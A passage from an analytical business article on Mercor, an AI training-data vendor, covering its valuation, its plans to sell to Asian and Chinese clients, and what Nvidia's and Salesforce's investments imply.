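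In July, The Next Web raised the broader concern that the price was higher than the evidence supported. Mercor had shown that labs would buy $167 million of work in a month, but not that they would keep doing so for years or that other businesses would buy on anything like that scale. The investors who waited until November saw four more months of results, which are public only through Sacra's estimate.

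Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants more customers there, including Chinese AI model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. In early December the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Foody replied that those clients bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to the Russian business site RB.RU, citing Forbes.

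Micro1 competes with Mercor, so its founder gains if labs take the accusation seriously. But investors might still have reason to worry, because one percent of $3 billion is $30 million a year, while a single large American lab may be spending hundreds of millions. Mercor would need a lot of Chinese business to make up for one such lab leaving over it.

### Nvidia as customer and shareholder

Since November, Nvidia has been a shareholder in Mercor as well as a customer. An investor that is also a customer can make a young company look stronger than it is. The investor's orders add to revenue, the higher revenue supports a higher valuation, and the higher valuation makes the investment look successful.

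In this case Nvidia would gain very little by buying data just to raise Mercor's valuation. Suppose it invested $100 million, an invented figure, for 0.5% of Mercor. If it then ordered an extra $10 million of data a year that it didn't need, Mercor's valuation might rise by $100 million, at 10 times revenue. Nvidia would have spent $10 million to increase the paper value of its stake by $500,000.

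Nvidia's investment is good evidence that it finds Mercor's data useful, since it has used the product, but weaker evidence that Mercor is worth $20 billion. A venture capital fund profits only if the shares go up. Nvidia may also want a reliable supplier, or more companies training open models on its chips, and it could accept a poor return on the shares in exchange.

Other labs might also worry that Nvidia could see what they tell Mercor, as Scale's customers worried about Meta. Nvidia's stake must be far smaller than Meta's 49% of Scale, because all the investors in the November round together bought only about 3.75% of Mercor. Nvidia also sells chips to most of the labs, so it has reason not to upset them. It is not public whether Nvidia received a seat on Mercor's board or a right to information about the business.

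Deeptune trains agents on copies of Salesforce's software, so Salesforce's investment may make a dispute over those copies less likely. Salesforce also builds its own agents, and the investment may give it a closer view of a company that helps other developers' agents do the same work.
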